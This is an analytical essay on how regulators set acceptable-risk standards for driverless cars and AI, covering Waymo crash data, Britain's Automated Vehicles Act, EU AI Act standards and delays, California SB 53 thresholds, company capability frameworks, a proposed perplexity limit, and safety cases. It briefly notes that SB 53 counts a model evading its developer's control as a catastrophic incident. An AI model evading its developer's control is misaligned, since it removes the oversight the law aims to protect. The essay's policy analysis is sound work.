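Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was the main contributor in 5 of 64 crashes, and possibly in another 5, so the car fails a standard that allows no avoidable crashes. A regulator could not use data from more miles to decide whether to require fewer crashes than an average driver has or no crashes that the car could have avoided.

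Waymo cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, in which releasing driverless cars when they were slightly better than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting for much better ones. This is a strong argument if the only alternative is today's human drivers. Streetsblog SF's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) rejects that assumption and compares driverless cars with public transport, which it considers much safer than any car. On that view, the average driver is the wrong benchmark even if Waymo beats it easily.

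### Harms that a total rate hides

A low overall crash rate can include a high rate for one group. In the IIHS study, Waymo's rate of crashes involving cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, but this estimate was based on three crashes and had an uncertainty interval of 0.38 to 3.69. More data helped in this case, and Waymo's latest figures show 9 crashes that injured cyclists, compared with about 65 expected for human drivers.

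The gains also vary by type of crash. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) reports 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections over 56.7 million miles (interval 87% to 99%). The latest figures show the same reduction at intersections but only 48% fewer injuries in front-to-rear crashes. In the IIHS data, Waymo cars rarely hit the vehicle in front, and in most of their two-vehicle front-to-rear crashes, the other vehicle hit them from behind. Whether those crashes should count against Waymo depends partly on whether a standard of safe driving includes being predictable to the driver behind.

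We can't learn much from deaths yet because they are so rare. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes over 50 million miles, but human drivers would have been involved in only about 1.1 over the same distance. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had no fatal crashes about a third of the time.

Other harms never enter the crash statistics. Streetsblog SF lists Waymo cars that blocked emergency vehicles, passed school buses or parked in bike lanes, and cites a report that Waymos spend nearly 15% more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft cars do. There is no agreed standard for how many injuries a blocked ambulance should count as. Because of new problems like these, Gilbert wants people to deliberate about safe roads instead of formalising safety in advance.

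About half the Waymos in the 64 crashes had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. Teoh and colleagues call this a statistical bias, but add that people could reasonably count it as a benefit. It biases a measure of how well the car drives, but it is a benefit if the standard is how many people get hurt.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles that aims to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and roads safer than they would be without these vehicles. While preparing the reform, the Law Commissions, which advise on changes to British law, also consulted on two other standards. One was being as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the other was being safer overall than the average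 driver.

A car can meet one of these aims without meeting the other. If average drivers have 4 crashes per million miles and careful ones have 2, a car with 3 would make the roads safer but would not match a careful driver. A car with 1.5 would beat the careful driver, but total crashes could still rise if it was so cheap and pleasant that people travelled three times as far.

British courts use nearly the same phrase. A person commits the offence of careless driving if they drive below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver. But a court judges one piece of driving after the event, whereas officials authorising a vehicle have to judge millions of miles it hasn't driven yet. They could read the phrase as setting a crash rate, though nobody has measured one for careful and competent drivers, or as a test of conduct. A car that hardly ever crashes but sometimes stops in front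 of a fire engine might meet the crash rate and fail the conduct test.

The statement of safety principles is supposed to deal with such questions. The Department for Transport called for evidence on it in June 2025, more than a year after the Act became law, and planned to have the full scheme in place in the second half of 2027. The phrase rules out the weakest benchmark, since a car that only matched the average driver would fail. How much better than average a car must be depends on what ministers write and how officials apply it.

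### Acceptable risk under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Providers of these systems must identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and reduce them until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". The provision does not set an acceptable level of risk or specify who should judge it. In practice the provider usually judges first, because most providers assess their own compliance.

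Orwat and colleagues wrote that the Commission's original proposal requires critical value judgements, including what level of risk is acceptable. They doubted that existing legislation could settle that level. Data-protection and equality laws are often compromises between interest groups, and they leave a lot of room for interpretation because judges apply them to particular cases afterwards, whereas a developer needs an answer before building the system.

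The Act relies on harmonised standards for detail. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them for ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. Once the Commission has listed a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a provider who follows it meets the duties it covers. Following a standard is voluntary, but providers who don't must show compliance another way. For some biometric systems, providers may assess themselves only if they apply harmonised standards or equivalent rules from the Commission; otherwise they need an outside assessor.

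Writing the standards took longer than the timetable allowed. The duties were to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI built into products such as medical devices. When the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, it had not listed a single harmonised standard for these duties. The most advanced draft, on quality management, had gone out for public comment only weeks before. International standards existed, such as ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI within an organisation, but following them did not create a presumption of compliance with the Act.

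The Commission gave the missing standards as a main reason for the delay, along with slow progress in setting up national authorities. It first proposed that the duties start only after it had confirmed that standards or other support were available, with final dates in case that never happened. The amendment took effect in July 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), it postponed the duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products. These are delays of 16 and 12 months.

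This disadvantages the people the duties were meant to protect. A job applicant wrongly rejected by software in early 2027 can still use equality or data-protection law. But Orwat and colleagues point out that such applicants often cannot tell that a system treated them unfairly, let alone prove it, and that this difficulty was one of the main reasons to regulate AI before it causes harm. Providers, meanwhile, avoid spending money on complying with rules whose details might change.

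Finished standards may still leave the level of acceptable risk open. ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management, requires manufacturers to set criteria for acceptable risk but does not set the level itself. ISO/IEC Guide 51, on which many product-safety standards draw, describes tolerable risk as the risk people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. If the AI standards follow this pattern, the legislature will have left the decision to a committee, and the committee will have left it to the provider. The provider would at least have to write down its criteria, so that an authority could challenge them.

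### A legal number for catastrophe

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, which applies from January 2026, sets numerical thresholds for part of its definition of catastrophic risk. It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

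A bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 set a different threshold, 100 deaths or serious injuries. OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An incident that killed 300 people would therefore exceed the thresholds in the California law and the New York bill but fall below OpenAI's. Counting the deaths is enough to determine whether an incident crosses each threshold, but not to show which threshold is right.

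The number settles less than it appears to, because it covers severity but not probability. SB 53 does not say whether a one-in-a-million chance of 60 deaths is "material", or whether one in a thousand is. The phrase "single incident" also matters. If bad advice from a chatbot killed 200 patients one at a time, the total would be four times the threshold, but no single incident would come near it. (Other laws would still apply, and the legislature had good reason to treat sudden disasters separately.)

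SB 53 uses another number to decide which models it covers, which are those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. If Kaplan counts operations as the law does, some of the year's most capable models fall outside the law's definition of a frontier model. The legislature seems to have foreseen the problem, since the law provides for yearly recommendations on updating the definitions. Until someone acts on them, the threshold is precise but may exclude models that the law should cover.

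### Capability thresholds left to companies

Developers look at what a model can do to judge whether it poses such a risk before anyone is hurt. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they define and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but it lets them choose the thresholds. The law also allows fines for developers that break their own frameworks. This makes the frameworks enforceable, but it also gives cautious companies a reason to prefer vague thresholds, which are harder to break.

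The wording tends to be vague. One of Anthropic's thresholds in 2025 was whether a model could "significantly" help people with basic technical training to make and use biological or similar weapons. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had not determined whether the model had crossed this threshold but could not clearly rule it out, so it applied the stricter protections anyway. Anthropic may not have known how much the model helped, and it may also not have decided how much help counts as significant. Further trials could resolve only the first question. Applying the stricter protections was a sensible response to both, but it would become expensive if the company could never rule out the threshold for any model.

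*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that capability scores measure a source of danger, not the danger itself. A model that scores well on biology questions adds little risk if nobody who wants a weapon can use it, and much more if thousands of such people can. Touzet and colleagues want developers to trace the steps from a capability to an injury, estimate how likely and how severe each outcome is, and give the results to a regulator, who would compare them with limits set beforehand. This would connect the companies' thresholds to SB 53's 50 casualties. But someone still has to choose the limits, and Touzet and colleagues deliberately leave that to policymakers.

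### Perplexity and the disputed limit

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

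Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Testers show the model a passage piece by piece and record the probability it gave to each piece that actually came next. If there are N pieces, with probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N))^(1/N)

If a model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. This means its average uncertainty was the same as in a choice between four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

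Perplexity is attractive because it is easy to measure and tends to fall as developers train larger models on more text, but it does not provide an obvious human level. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) that people did worse at this task than even a small version of GPT-3, a model far less capable than people at most work. On this measure, AI passed human ability years ago. The companies would have to set a limit somewhere beyond that point, and they could not use human performance to decide where.

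Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offering to collaborate, but raised three objections. The first is that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for completing tasks. This can make it much better at writing software, for example, without making it any better at predicting the next word of a news article. The second objection is that a limit on perplexity would therefore push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

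The third objection is that companies could easily game the measure. In the example above, a company could halve every probability and spread the other half thinly over 100,000 words. The perplexity would rise from 4 to almost 8, making the model look much weaker, although it would still rank the possible next words in the same order. An inspector with full access could probably catch this trick, but companies might find subtler ones.

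All three objections are about the measure, and evidence can largely settle them. Researchers can check how well perplexity predicts performance on real tasks, and how much reinforcement learning weakens the link. If Kaplan is right, the companies need a better measure, but even a perfect one would not determine where they should stop. Suppose everyone accepted a test that scored capability from 0 to 100 and could not be gamed. Whether to stop at 70 or at 80 would still depend on how much danger people are willing to accept in exchange for new medicines and cheaper software, and on who may accept it for everyone else. It would also depend on which safeguards are "adequate", and that word has no agreed threshold either.

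Facts could largely settle where to set the limit if danger rose sharply at a particular score. If the chance of disaster were 0.1% at a score of 74 and 40% at 75, nearly everyone would put the limit at 74 or below, however much they differed about acceptable risk. If the chance rose by half a percentage point with each point of score, the same people would choose very different limits. Nobody yet knows which is closer to the truth, so it makes sense to study how danger grows with capability before debating an exact limit. Companies that train more capable models in the meantime will have accepted some level of risk without agreeing on how much is acceptable.

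### Deciding case by case

Regulators and companies can also judge each system separately. Waymo decides whether a new version of its software is ready by preparing a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Developers of frontier models have begun to write safety cases too. A safety case can account for details that a general rule would miss, such as whether a nurse reads a chatbot's answers within minutes. Someone must still decide which risks are unreasonable, and at first the company does.

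The quality of the decision also depends on whether the person making it understands the argument. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) write that a good safety case used to be evidence of understanding, because people learned about a system by writing one. They warn that this evidence is less reliable when people work under time pressure and use AI tools that write fluent documents. They propose that decision-makers sign a statement of what they do and don't understand, and that others test whether the decision-makers can explain the argument, predict what would follow from it, and revise it.

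They tried the method on an imaginary robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write its code, and on the argument that superhuman AI would kill everyone. They found that the method could be applied to both and improved the safety case itself, but they did not give anyone the tests. The method also involves checking whether simplifications in a safety case are "true enough" for the decision. That depends on how much error is acceptable, so better understanding can clarify the choice of standard, but people still have to make it.

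Case-by-case decisions also need information that outsiders may not have. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that driverless-car companies must report crashes but not mileage. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but other companies don't, so outsiders can't calculate those companies' crash rates. Barrett and colleagues likewise found that frontier model developers don't give their customers safety cases to build on.

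### Comparing the remedies

Each remedy leaves somebody with discretion, though often not the person the law appears to put in charge.

| Remedy | What it settles | What stays open | Who gains discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a number | Which side of the line a measured case falls on | Whether the line is in the right place, and what to do about harms it leaves out | Whoever defines and measures the quantity |
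| Refer to a model person | What kind of performance to compare with | What that person would do in a new situation, and how often they would fail | Officials and courts |
| Delegate to a standards body | What procedures and evidence are enough | Often, how much risk is acceptable | Committee members, then companies |
| Decide case by case | Whether one system may be used in one setting | The next case | The decision-maker, and whoever supplies the evidence |
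| Wait | That the new duties do not apply yet | What they will require when they do | Companies already selling systems |

For the clinics' chatbot, a numerical standard works for dangerous advice, since physicians mostly agree on which answers are dangerous and can count them. But it has the same faults as other precise rules, and it would not count a patient who loses their job because of cautious advice. A model person is a good standard for a task that people already do well. "As safe as a competent nurse giving advice by phone" would answer many questions about the chatbot that no one had thought of in advance. This kind of standard helps little when an AI model does something no person can do, such as designing thousands of new molecules a day, because there is no careful and competent human to compare it with.

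A standards body could specify how many answers to test, who should rate them and how to report disagreement. Its experts know much more about testing than legislators do, but they have no special authority to decide how many patients a clinic may put at risk to save money. Legislators who delegate that decision should say so openly and keep the power to overrule it. Deciding case by case suits a system that few clinics use, or one whose risks vary a lot between clinics. With thousands of systems, it becomes slow and inconsistent unless the decision-makers publish their reasons and follow them in later cases.

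Waiting is reasonable if something is likely to arrive, such as better data or a finished standard, and if stopgap rules protect people until then. Waiting for a standard that nobody is writing only prolongs the present arrangement. A fixed end date helps because it puts pressure on the drafters, but duties can then take effect before the standards are ready, which could still happen in the EU.

In practice lawmakers combine the remedies. California's SB 53 defines how much harm counts as a catastrophe and lets companies choose their own warning thresholds. Britain uses a model person as its standard, leaves ministers to describe that person, and has officials authorise each vehicle. These combinations can work well if someone can review the vaguer part. California's is weaker than Britain's in this respect, because SB 53 makes companies publish and follow their thresholds but doesn't make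 any official responsible for deciding whether a threshold is too high.
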